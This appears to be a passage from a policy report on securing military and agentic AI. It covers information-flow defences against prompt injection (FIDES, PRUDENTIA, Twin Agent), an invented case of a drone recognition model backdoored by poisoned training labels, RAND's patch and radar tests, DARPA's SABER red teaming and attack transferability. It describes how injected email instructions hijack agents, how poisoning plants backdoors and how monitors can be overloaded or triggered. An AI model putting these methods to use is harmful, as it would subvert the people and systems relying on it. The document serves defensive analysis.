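The committee warned that such guardrails may make a model less accurate. Its example was GPT-4, whose confidence in its answers predicted their accuracy less well after OpenAI added guardrails. But that change came from further training of the model, so it is weak evidence about external monitors, which don't change the model.

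Attackers may target the monitor too. DoD's guide mentions flooding a system with junk data, which can make monitoring more expensive. An adversary who knows the limits could also ground the drones by triggering the fallback, without deceiving anyone. A good fallback therefore keeps part of the mission going.

### Separating an agent's orders from its reading

An agent based on a language model can read a stranger's email and also send mail, delete files or make payments. The *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, divides these abilities between two models. A planner takes the user's instructions and controls the tools but does not read untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

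Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES that adds labels to this pattern. Every piece of data carries one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination. If one input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against fixed rules:

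- The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.
- It may also send data out if every recipient has permission to read that data.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's latest message to an outsider. If the planner reads this email, its later decisions count as untrusted. The agent then can't send the message to the outsider, who has no permission to read it, but it can still send the summary to the manager if the manager is allowed to read all the emails. These rules apply however persuasive the email is, but the attacker can still put false information in the email that ends up in the summary.

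FIDES normally hides an email from the planner by storing it as a numbered variable. The planner can have the quarantined model summarise variable 3, then send the summary, without reading the email or the summary. This doesn't work for a request such as "do the tasks in this email", because the planner has to read the tasks to carry them out. It can open the variable, but then most consequential actions need a person's approval.

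Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, improved on this with PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules in advance. It has to justify opening a variable, and it can ask the user to vouch for the contents once. For an email with ten tasks, that means one approval instead of ten. The team tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated office that Nasr and colleagues also used. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the agents completed these shares of the tasks without any human approval:

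| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini model and no limit on how many actions people could approve, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. Fewer approval requests also make the system safer, because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

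No attack on AgentDojo could succeed against PRUDENTIA, but this follows from the rules and an assumption that people would reject harmful requests. The team measured attacks on a second benchmark, WASP, in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers hijacked an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never hijacked PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model and site. However, WASP suits this design unusually well because its only tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which don't require the planner to read untrusted text.

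Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, limit the amount of untrusted text that reaches the planner instead of labelling it. One agent reads everything but can't act. It sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second agent, which acts without seeing the original text. On AgentDojo, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this design completed 62.9% of tasks and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. An undefended agent completed 61.9%, and attacks on it succeeded 41.5% of the time. CaMeL, an earlier design that mostly fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of tasks. (It scored about 35% in its developers' own tests, which allowed more retries.)

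Hu and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on an agent that repairs software. They took full control of the reading agent and used it to send hints designed to mislead the acting agent, which carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). It did not do so again when the team repeated each of those 11 tasks five times, so the attack's success seems to depend partly on chance. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. PRUDENTIA offers a firmer guarantee as long as the labels are correct, while Twin Agent needs fewer task-specific rules.

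In both designs, most of the protection comes from restricting what the agent can do. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured this with 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent. Rewriting the messages in a rigid format reduced the number that worked to 92. Giving the tools to a separate agent reduced it to two, although nobody had adapted the attacks to the new design.

### An incident from first alarm to recovery

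The following incident and its numbers are invented. A reconnaissance unit uses a recognition model to find vehicles in video from its drones. Nine days ago it replaced version 6 with version 7, because version 6 performed badly in snow. The drones also carry thermal cameras, and a monitor tracks what percentage of the vehicles they detect are also found by the model. The figure is normally about 93%, and the monitor raises an alarm if it falls below 85%. One morning the alarm goes off because the model has found only 140 of 200 vehicles, or 70%.

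During the fallback, the monitor stops sending the model's results to other systems. The drones continue on their routes under an ordinary autopilot, and two analysts watch the video with the thermal detections marked on it. The analysts can't cover as many roads as the model did, so the commander chooses which ones matter most. The unit also warns everyone who has relied on its reports of empty roads since version 7 came into use.

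Before anyone restarts or replaces anything, technicians preserve the evidence by copying the model, the original video, the logs and the software settings to storage that the operating team can't change. They also record a hash of each file and freeze the training data. Installing a new model first might erase the only copy of the one that failed.

*Telling an attack from an ordinary failure.* As a rule of thumb, the agencies' guidance treats gradual changes as a sign of natural drift in the data and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack. But a patient attacker can make changes slowly, as in the "boiling frog" attacks on network monitors, and a snowfall or a software update can cause a sudden drop in performance. The guidance itself lists a switch from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change, as a cause of drift. The team therefore checks for harmless explanations and finds that the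 lenses are clean, several drones have the same problem, and nobody has updated the cameras.

Version 7 missed 48 of the 52 vehicles that had strips of pale netting across the bonnet, but only 12 of the other 148, which is close to its normal rate. When the team runs version 6 on the same video, it finds 36 of the 52. Snow or a faulty camera would not produce this pattern, so the team suspects the training data for version 7.

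The ledger shows that this data included 310 pictures of vehicles with netting, all from one road, labelled "no vehicle". The labelling software had treated every picture in which version 6 found nothing as a picture of an empty road. The adversary only had to keep driving vehicles with netting past the drones, without any break-in, and each one that version 6 missed helped train version 7 to miss more. The unit can't tell from the pictures whether this was deliberate, since netting is ordinary camouflage. It treats it as an attack anyway, because the adversary may have noticed that the netting works.

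*Restoring an earlier model.* The team checks that the stored copy of version 6 matches its hash in the ledger and that its training ended before the first of the 310 pictures. It then reinstalls version 6. According to DoD's guide, packaging a model in a software container with everything it needs to run makes this kind of rollback easier. But version 6 still misses 16 of the 52 vehicles with netting and performs badly in snow, so the analysts stay on duty, and a thermal detection alone is enough to report a vehicle.

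People correct the labels on the 310 pictures and check the others that the software labelled. The team then trains version 8 from version 6 rather than taking the greater risk of repairing version 7, because removing a backdoor is unreliable. They test version 8 on new video of vehicles with netting, with other coverings and with no covering. Even if it finds all of 60 vehicles with netting, its true miss rate could be almost 5%, at 95% confidence, so it runs alongside the analysts for a week before anyone relies on it. The team also changes the labelling rule, because version 9 could otherwise be backdoored in the same way.

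DoD's guide lists many of the necessary controls, including incident handling, protected logs, copies of earlier versions and failing "in a known state". It leaves each organisation to choose among them and work out a procedure.

### Retraining on field data

The unit had a good reason to retrain its model, since version 6 could not cope with snow. A model that is never retrained on field data gets worse as the weather, the landscape and the adversary's equipment change. But the adversary controls much of what the drones record, so it can influence what the next version learns. The National Academies committee called this an inherent trade-off.

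Some standard remedies don't solve the problem of poisoned retraining data. The agencies recommend removing statistically unusual examples before training, but examples of a new type of camouflage are also unusual, and teaching the model to recognise them may be the purpose of retraining. The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest this may offer little protection against a backdoor.

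Checks on how data enters the training set are more promising. In the invented incident, the thermal camera had detected the vehicles in the 310 pictures, so the unit would probably have caught the false labels if a person had reviewed every picture on which the two sensors disagreed. The unit could also limit how many pictures come from one road or one week, and keep a fixed set of test pictures on a separate network where the adversary can't influence them. The agencies want developers to verify and validate a model each time it takes in new data or user feedback. DoD's guide calls for organisations to define the conditions for retraining before the system is used.

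All these checks take time, which the adversary can exploit. If the checks take five days and the adversary changes its camouflage every seven, each new model is up to date for at most two days. The unit might then do better to keep a stable model and rely more on its thermal cameras and analysts.

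## Testing defences with red teams and in the field

Laboratory tests often give the attacker the model's weights and full control of the input. An adversary in the field has to obtain that access, and the attack has to work despite weather, distance and movement. Many published attacks failed against commercial cars outside the laboratory, although a few worked reliably. Public evidence about military systems is much scarcer and comes mainly from one operational study, scattered reports from the war in Ukraine, and the plans for a US programme that attacks military robots in realistic exercises.

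### RAND's operational study

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical US force searching for a valuable enemy target. The force has cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and relies on AI to sort the data because people can review only a small part of it. The adversary has to hide the target by physical means such as paint, reflectors or altered radio signals. The team left out attacks through a hacked network, partly because an intruder with that access could do more destructive things than alter pictures.

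The researchers first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and attacked it with different amounts of information. An attacker without the classifier's weights had to develop the attack on a stand-in model.

| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The weights | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
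| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything about the model secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and a model that is right 18% of the time is of little use. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are very similar, which may have made it unusually easy to build a good stand-in for the target model. But when the team blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy rose only to 20%. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data, because each missing piece makes more work for the adversary, but also to weigh that benefit against the cost of protection.

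They also tried keeping spare models, so that the owner could switch if an adversary stole the one in use. The owner has to divide the training data among the models, which makes each of them weaker. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, were right 10% to 12% of the time against the least informed attacker, compared with 18% for the single model. Scrambling the pixels before the model processed them made attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by about 20%.

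For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They used three object-detection models, which find and label objects in a picture, and designed printed patches with full knowledge of each model. When the team added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches still caused errors at 100 feet, where models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly enough for it to work.

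Surveillance aircraft fly far higher. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which limits it to targets that rarely move. They add that even if a patch fooled the model in 99% of frames, at 30 frames per second it would still identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, so a real patch might hide the vehicle for longer stretches.

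The Jeep test is strong evidence about high-altitude surveillance but weaker evidence about small attack drones, which have to come within 100 feet of their targets. The models were also imperfect, since none had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for the desert, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building.

Fooling radar requires other methods. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from many echoes as the sensor moves, and metal corners appear as bright spots. The team added simulated foot-wide reflectors to vehicles in a set of radar pictures. The model's score for finding and labelling vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors raised the score to 56. Bright spots also attract attention, so an adversary who uses reflectors might only prompt the other side to send a camera. The team did not test larger reflectors,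 which they expected could hide a whole scene.

Crude methods of disguising intercepted speech worked better than a calculated attack. A model that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on ordinary recordings. Computed noise that people can barely hear reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, to 32%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the computed noise was designed to fool transcription software. The computed noise also failed when the team transmitted it by radio. By then, other researchers had developed an attack that worked over the air 70% to 100% of the time without the model's weights, though typically in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use.

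They conclude overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and simpler methods often work better. They could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the original papers reported only the best examples. But they did not study decoys, which an adversary could use to waste analysts' time or draw fire.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch does not fool a radar. They warn against doing this carelessly, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its label for the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement.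 Nobody had attacked the car, but two of its three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian, so a majority vote would have failed too. The team recommends that a system keep tracking an object even while the object's identity is uncertain.

They also compare AI with radar and radio in the Second World War, when both sides repeatedly found ways to defeat each other's equipment. The side that noticed a failure and replaced its equipment sooner gained the advantage. For AI, they estimate hours to distribute a software update, days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, and weeks to train people. The time needed to notice an attack is hardest to predict, because a well-hidden vehicle doesn't trigger an alarm.

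### How much access an attack needs

The National Academies committee thought that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, though some might transfer from other models. RAND's results help to test this view. An attacker with neither the training data nor the design did most of the damage done by the attacker who had the weights, so transfer is a serious risk. In the Jeep test, however, access was not the main obstacle, because the team had complete knowledge of the models and still could not make the patches work from greater heights. Protecting the weights may therefore not stop transferred attacks, and an adversary who steals the weights still has to deliver the attack.

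The committee also found that standard image collections are inadequate for simulating attacks during operations, and that researchers poorly understand how attacks affect people and AI working together. An analyst may notice a patch that fools the model, or may trust the model and never look at the picture.

### Evidence from the battlefield

Official statements seem to conflict on whether attacks on AI systems work outside the laboratory. NIST wrote that they "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says on its *SABER* programme page that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. Both statements can be true, because criminals have fooled civilian face checks and researchers have fooled cars on roads,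 but neither shows what would happen to a military system in combat.

The best-known wartime example is the use of car tyres on Russian bombers. Satellite photographs from 2023 show tyres laid across the wings and bodies of aircraft at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. Others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

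The photographs show that Russia put tyres on its aircraft. Moore's remark is evidence that the tyres can confuse some models, though she gave no test results. Russia's purpose has only been inferred, and there is no public evidence that any weapon missed because of the tyres. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers that had tyres on their wings, but people steered the drones by video, so the strikes are little evidence of how the tyres affect machine vision. If the tyres work, they fit RAND's expectation that an adversary will prefer something cheap to a calculated pattern.

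Decoys have a clearer record. Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators had apparently mistaken the copies for real launchers, so the decoys fooled people rather than an AI system. Even so, the case shows how effective a cheap false target can be. RAND's study did not cover false targets.

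### SABER's exercises

DARPA's earlier programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), concentrated on defence. In the early 2020s it funded new defences and public tools for testing them. The tools included Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. They made it easier to compare defences, but mostly on stored data or in simulation.

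DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out two nine-month exercises that test working military machines. In the first, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, lidar and radar. In the second, the red team tries to make rotary-wing drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The drones will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors.

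Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The first measures a baseline using only existing attack tools. In the other three, a government team uses new tools developed by contractors. The vehicles come from existing research projects, whose teams act as the blue team.

The red team receives no passwords, weights or hidden ways into the system before the exercise, but it will get different amounts of information in different experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access; with hidden-box access, an attacker cannot even query the model. Comparing the results could show how much an adversary gains by stealing a real military model. RAND tested the benefit of stealing a model only on tiny photographs.

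The red team's attacks count only if they target the AI. The team may break into a computer to steal a model's weights or change a camera's output, but it may not take over the steering directly. It may also try to poison the data used for retraining, though the blue team might not use that data. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and training process around it.

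The exercises also address the committee's point about people, because the red team's results will depend partly on how much it worsens the decisions of a person supervising the machine. The exercises exclude generative models, so they will not test the printed prompt injections that fooled a robotic vehicle in 2025.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA wants one number that reflects how much damage an attack does and how much effort it takes:

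R = 1 / ( θ₁·P + θ₂·T + θ₃·C )

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 miles per hour, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the lowest possible R is 1. DARPA's targets are increases of 10% over the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

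The following invented results use equal weights:

| Attack | P | T | C | R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.14 | – |
| More damage, same time and cost | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.73 | +27% |
| Same damage, half the time and cost | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.00 | +40% |

The third attack meets the final target without slowing the vehicle further. That may be a gain for an adversary, who can repeat a cheap attack more often. But judging how badly an attack affects the vehicle requires P as well as R. Scores from the two exercises may also not be comparable, because DARPA can change the weights between them and will calculate the scales for time and cost from each baseline.

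In his slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) calls 1/R a stand-in for operational security risk, but a lower value means a greater risk. In the table, 1/R falls from 0.47 to 0.37 when the attack does more damage.

The slides also seem to contain a mistake about the drones. They use the mission success rate for normal performance but the mission failure rate for performance under attack. Suppose drones normally complete 80% of their missions and an attack reduces this to 20%. Dividing the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate gives P = 80/80 = 1, the value for an attack that does no damage. A useless attack would leave the failure rate at 20% and give P = 20/80 = 0.25, so it would score higher than the damaging one.

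The call for bids avoids this problem by defining P as the ratio of performance with the attack to performance without it, using the same measure for both. It describes the red team's aim as reducing the drones' success rate. In the example, P is then 20/80 = 0.25 for the damaging attack and 1 for the useless one. This is almost certainly the intended definition, since the slides describe the figure measured under attack as a measure of the blue system's performance.

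### Progress in 2026 and feedback to defenders

DARPA had told bidders to expect SABER to start in early November 2025, but BAE Systems' contract dates from 1 February 2026, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts the contract's value at $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

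SABER offers a method of measurement, but these announcements contain no test results, so it provides no public evidence yet on whether the attacks work. The schedule allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the programme started in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. The baseline experiment, and perhaps two more, may therefore already have taken place. The public may never see the full results, because much of the work is secret.

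Even good results would not directly show which defences work. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that making the blue team's systems more robust is outside its scope. The red team will still share feedback with the blue team. In March 2025, DARPA said the aim was to improve security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

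That feedback could be valuable, especially if it identifies the stage at which an attack succeeded. A team whose drone failed because of a patch might retrain the model or add a sensor, while a team whose training data had been altered would need to secure its data store. To test a repair, the owner would have to make it between experiments and let the red team repeat the attack, ideally on an unrepaired machine as well. The red team should then try to get round the repair, since many of the defences in earlier tests failed only against attackers who knew about them.

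## Why an adversary may share the same weaknesses, and the argument for secrecy

Much of SABER's work is secret. In 2023, the National Academies committee had already advised the Air Force to appropriately classify research on blue teaming and on ways to defeat AI systems (counter-AI), because "the adversary may be vulnerable to similar attacks". This advice did not cover red teaming, which the committee's chapter lists separately.

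The committee says only that the adversary "may" be vulnerable, and the appropriate level for some of the work could be no classification at all. Its reason for secrecy concerns the adversary's flaws. If an attack that the blue team has learned to stop also works on the adversary's systems, publishing the defence could deprive the United States of a weapon. This differs from the more obvious reason, which is that a test report listing the flaws of an American drone would help anybody who wants to attack the drone. The Air Force would keep that report secret even if the adversary had no AI.

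The committee did not spell this argument out. It needs four premises:

1. An attack that works on American systems also works on the adversary's.
2. A description of the defence reveals the attack.
3. The adversary does not already know the attack.
4. Once the adversary knows, it can fix the weakness.

If any of these is false, publication does little harm of the kind the committee had in mind. If each has a 70% chance of being true for a given piece of research, independently of the others, there is only a 24% chance that all four are true. They can also be true of one finding and false of another, so the argument may justify secrecy for only part of this research.

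### How often attacks carry over

American researchers can rarely test an attack on the adversary's own model. The case for a shared weakness therefore rests on transferability.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports an early experiment on handwritten digits. The researchers split 50,000 training images into five sets with no images in common and, for each of five learning methods, trained one model on each set. They then built attacks on every model and tried them on the others that used the same method. More than 94% of attacks carried over between models using logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted pixel values, and at least 49% carried over between neural networks.

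Attacks carried over less evenly from one method to another. Neural networks were the most resistant, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered images, depending on which method the team had attacked. Decision trees, which label an image through a series of yes-or-no questions, misread between 47% and 89%. A majority vote of all five methods still failed on up to 44%. The team also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. For each classifier, the team sent 800 queries, trained a substitute logistic regression model on the answers, and altered images to fool that model. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the altered images and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

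These rates probably overstate the problem for harder tasks. Digits are simple, and in the tests within one method, the attack on neural networks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Changes that large can lower a model's accuracy by spoiling the picture, even if the two models share no weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of many later studies and limits the changes in its main tests to 4 of 255 brightness steps, or 1.6% of the range.

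They tested *purifiers*, which clean an image before a classifier labels it. The attacker had full access to one purifier and none to the targets, which used filtering, compression or diffusion models. On average, 80.4% of the attacks carried over to the targets. However, the team used the same classifier with every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect. An adversary's system would probably have a different classifier as well, so the rate against it could be much lower.

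### What makes two models alike

The most widely cited explanation is the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, describes a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues that traces the weakness to patterns in the data rather than to any particular training method. If a meaningless pattern of pixels helps separate trucks from buses in a set of photographs, any model that learns from similar photographs may rely on it, whatever the model's design. An attack that alters the pattern then works on every model that relies on it.

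A controlled experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this. A network often has to store more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlap. The experimenters trained pairs of models from different random starting points. When the features in the data were correlated in one overall pattern, both models arranged them similarly, and 98% of attacks on one model also worked on the other. That rate fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated.

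*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that whether an attack on one detector also fooled another depended more on the relationship between the two than on either detector alone. For one type of attack, the best predictor of transfer was a shared backbone, the large network at the core of a detector. For another, it was shared pretraining and training data.

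Defences can make models more alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models are better than ordinary ones as stand-ins for the model an attacker wants to fool. They learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, so an attack that disturbs those parts tends to work on other adversarially trained models. Wang and colleagues similarly found that two hardened models of different designs could share more weaknesses than a hardened and an ordinary model of the same design. If the United States and its adversary both harden their models by the standard published methods, the first premise may become more plausible as their defences improve.

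### When an attack fails to carry over

Attacks that need one particular wrong answer are much less likely to transfer to another model. The 2020 survey cites experiments on large image models in which attacks that caused any error transferred easily, while attacks meant to produce a chosen label rarely produced it on a second model. This limits an adversary who wants a truck to be classified as an ambulance. It offers less protection to someone looking for hidden trucks with a model that only answers "vehicle" or "no vehicle", because the only error that model can make on a truck is to miss it.

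It also matters where the attack enters the model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with two networks that always give the same answer but store information differently. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of internal numbers and w says how much each number counts. The second network rearranges the internal numbers with a matrix Q and adjusts w to compensate, so the output is unchanged. An attack on the input must affect both networks equally, because they give the same answer to every input. An attack that adds δ directly to the internal numbers changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), and these are equal only if the two arrangements happen to line up. If Q is a random rotation of H numbers, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect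 on the first. With 4,096 internal numbers that is 1.2%, and half the time it pushes the answer the wrong way for the attacker.

Paint and camouflage change the input, so these attacks can carry over between ordinary image classifiers. But for models that attach an image encoder to a language model, Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is the real input and that a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. This would explain why image attacks did not carry over between such models in two earlier studies. When Gupta's team tuned hostile text on two models and tried it on 14 others, it carried over, but its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. It seemed to work better on models built on the same language model.

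Outside the laboratory, the attack also has to work despite distance and movement, and most published attacks on road signs failed against commercial cars. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise, that two sides training similar models on similar data are likely to share kinds of weakness. This is all that the committee's phrase "similar attacks" requires. Whether a particular attack works on both sides' models without further tuning has to be tested.

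### Shared ancestors

Such testing is easier if the adversary's model was adapted from an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anybody can download. According to the study of deepfake detectors, earlier research found that adapted models can inherit meaningless patterns from pretraining, and that attacks built on the original model can still work on them. An attacker who knows which model the target was adapted from therefore starts with something much closer to the target than an ordinary stand-in.

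Chinese military researchers have used both American and Chinese open-weight models. In 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and other institutions described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's Llama. Several PLA tenders in 2025 named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The PLA also wants to use AI for many of the same tasks that American forces use it for. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a Georgetown University review of three years of PLA purchase requests, which cover ship tracking, target acquisition and drone swarms, among other things.

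American and allied developers use the same Chinese models. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Anysphere, is built on Kimi, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, and that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer-service agent. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0 found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's model had government funding and was Japan's largest at its launch. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen. None of these is a military system, but they show how easily organisations on opposite sides can end up using models derived from the same one. The organisations may not know this because, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out,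 developers can rename an adapted model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

One model can also derive from another through *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Military Times, 2026) found that military-linked researchers had distilled models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could handle sensitive code inside military networks.

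Papernot and colleagues built stand-ins for Amazon's and Google's classifiers by training models on the targets' answers, and distillation works in much the same way. A distilled model might therefore inherit some of the original's weaknesses. But their stand-ins copied whole digit classifiers, while a model trained on code summaries copies one narrow skill, and nobody in the review tested whether attacks carry over. The evidence on ancestry also comes mostly from language models. Chinese military researchers have distilled image models for drones and for spotting targets at sea, but the original models may not have been American.

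### What a description of a defence gives away

Describing some defences also means describing the attack. Readers of a recipe for adversarial training learn what changes the engineers made to the images, and readers of a paper on detecting strips of netting learn that netting works. The Reuters review includes a Chinese example. In January 2026, researchers at China's Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", a way of copying a model's abilities without access to its weights. They proposed masking information that a model's public outputs reveal. American readers can learn from the paper what kind of copying worries Chinese military engineers and where to look for the leaked information.

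Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker can use a public version of a defence as a stand-in for private versions of the same type. Hiding the weights of an American purifier would then achieve little if the purifier works much like a public one. The warning also applies to systems that switch at random between several defences, because one attack may beat all of them.

The National Academies committee warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, even without altering it, gains an important tool for finding ways to make the system fail. For example, if the data included pictures of American vehicles under a new type of camouflage, the adversary would learn that the developers had prepared for it. The adversary would also learn from gaps in the data what the developers had not prepared for.

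Many other defences reveal no attack. Signed records of training data, separate networks, a second sensor and limits on an agent's tools work in much the same way against many attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet. A paper explaining how to stop an email assistant from sending files to strangers gives an adversary no attack on other email assistants that it couldn't find elsewhere. The committee's sentence covers "this work" as a whole, so it includes research for which the second premise is plainly false.

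### What the adversary already knows

General methods of attack are public. In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute describes how attackers can use transferability and says researchers at the institute have demonstrated it many times. Chinese researchers contribute to the same public literature. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, for example, has six authors, four of whom work at Anhui University or Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

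An adversary that knows how to compute a patch may still not know the details of a particular military system, such as which camera an American drone carries, how large a vehicle appears in its pictures, or the fact that the drone's model misses trucks with pale netting. It also may not know which of its own models American researchers have studied. Secrecy can protect facts like these until somebody steals them or works them out from the system's behaviour.

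The hard cases fall between a published method and a measured flaw. Researchers on both sides read the same papers, start from similar models and work on similar problems, so a Chinese laboratory may already have an idea that seems new to an American team. Neither side can check what the other knows. A team that guesses wrong may protect an idea the other side already has, or give away a real advantage.

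### Whether the adversary could fix it

Zhang and colleagues write in their operational study for RAND that it is often trivial to update a model against a specific attack once its owner has detected it. In their test with simulated radar reflectors, retraining restored nearly all of the model's performance. An adversary that read about the reflectors in an American paper could retrain its own model in the same way.

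The general weakness is much harder to remove. After years of open research, attacks still fool the best public models on about a quarter of tiny photographs, even when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Telling an adversary that its image models are vulnerable would not enable it to fix them. The adversary could add a second sensor or have people check more pictures, but it could do that without being told.

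This creates a tension in the committee's argument. Attacks that work on the most models tend to exploit something those models have in common, which makes the weakness hard to fix, so publishing them gives an adversary little help. A quirk of one model is easy to fix, but the adversary's model is less likely to share it. Secrecy is most useful when both sides share a weakness that is easy to fix, for example because neither side's training data includes a certain physical disguise.

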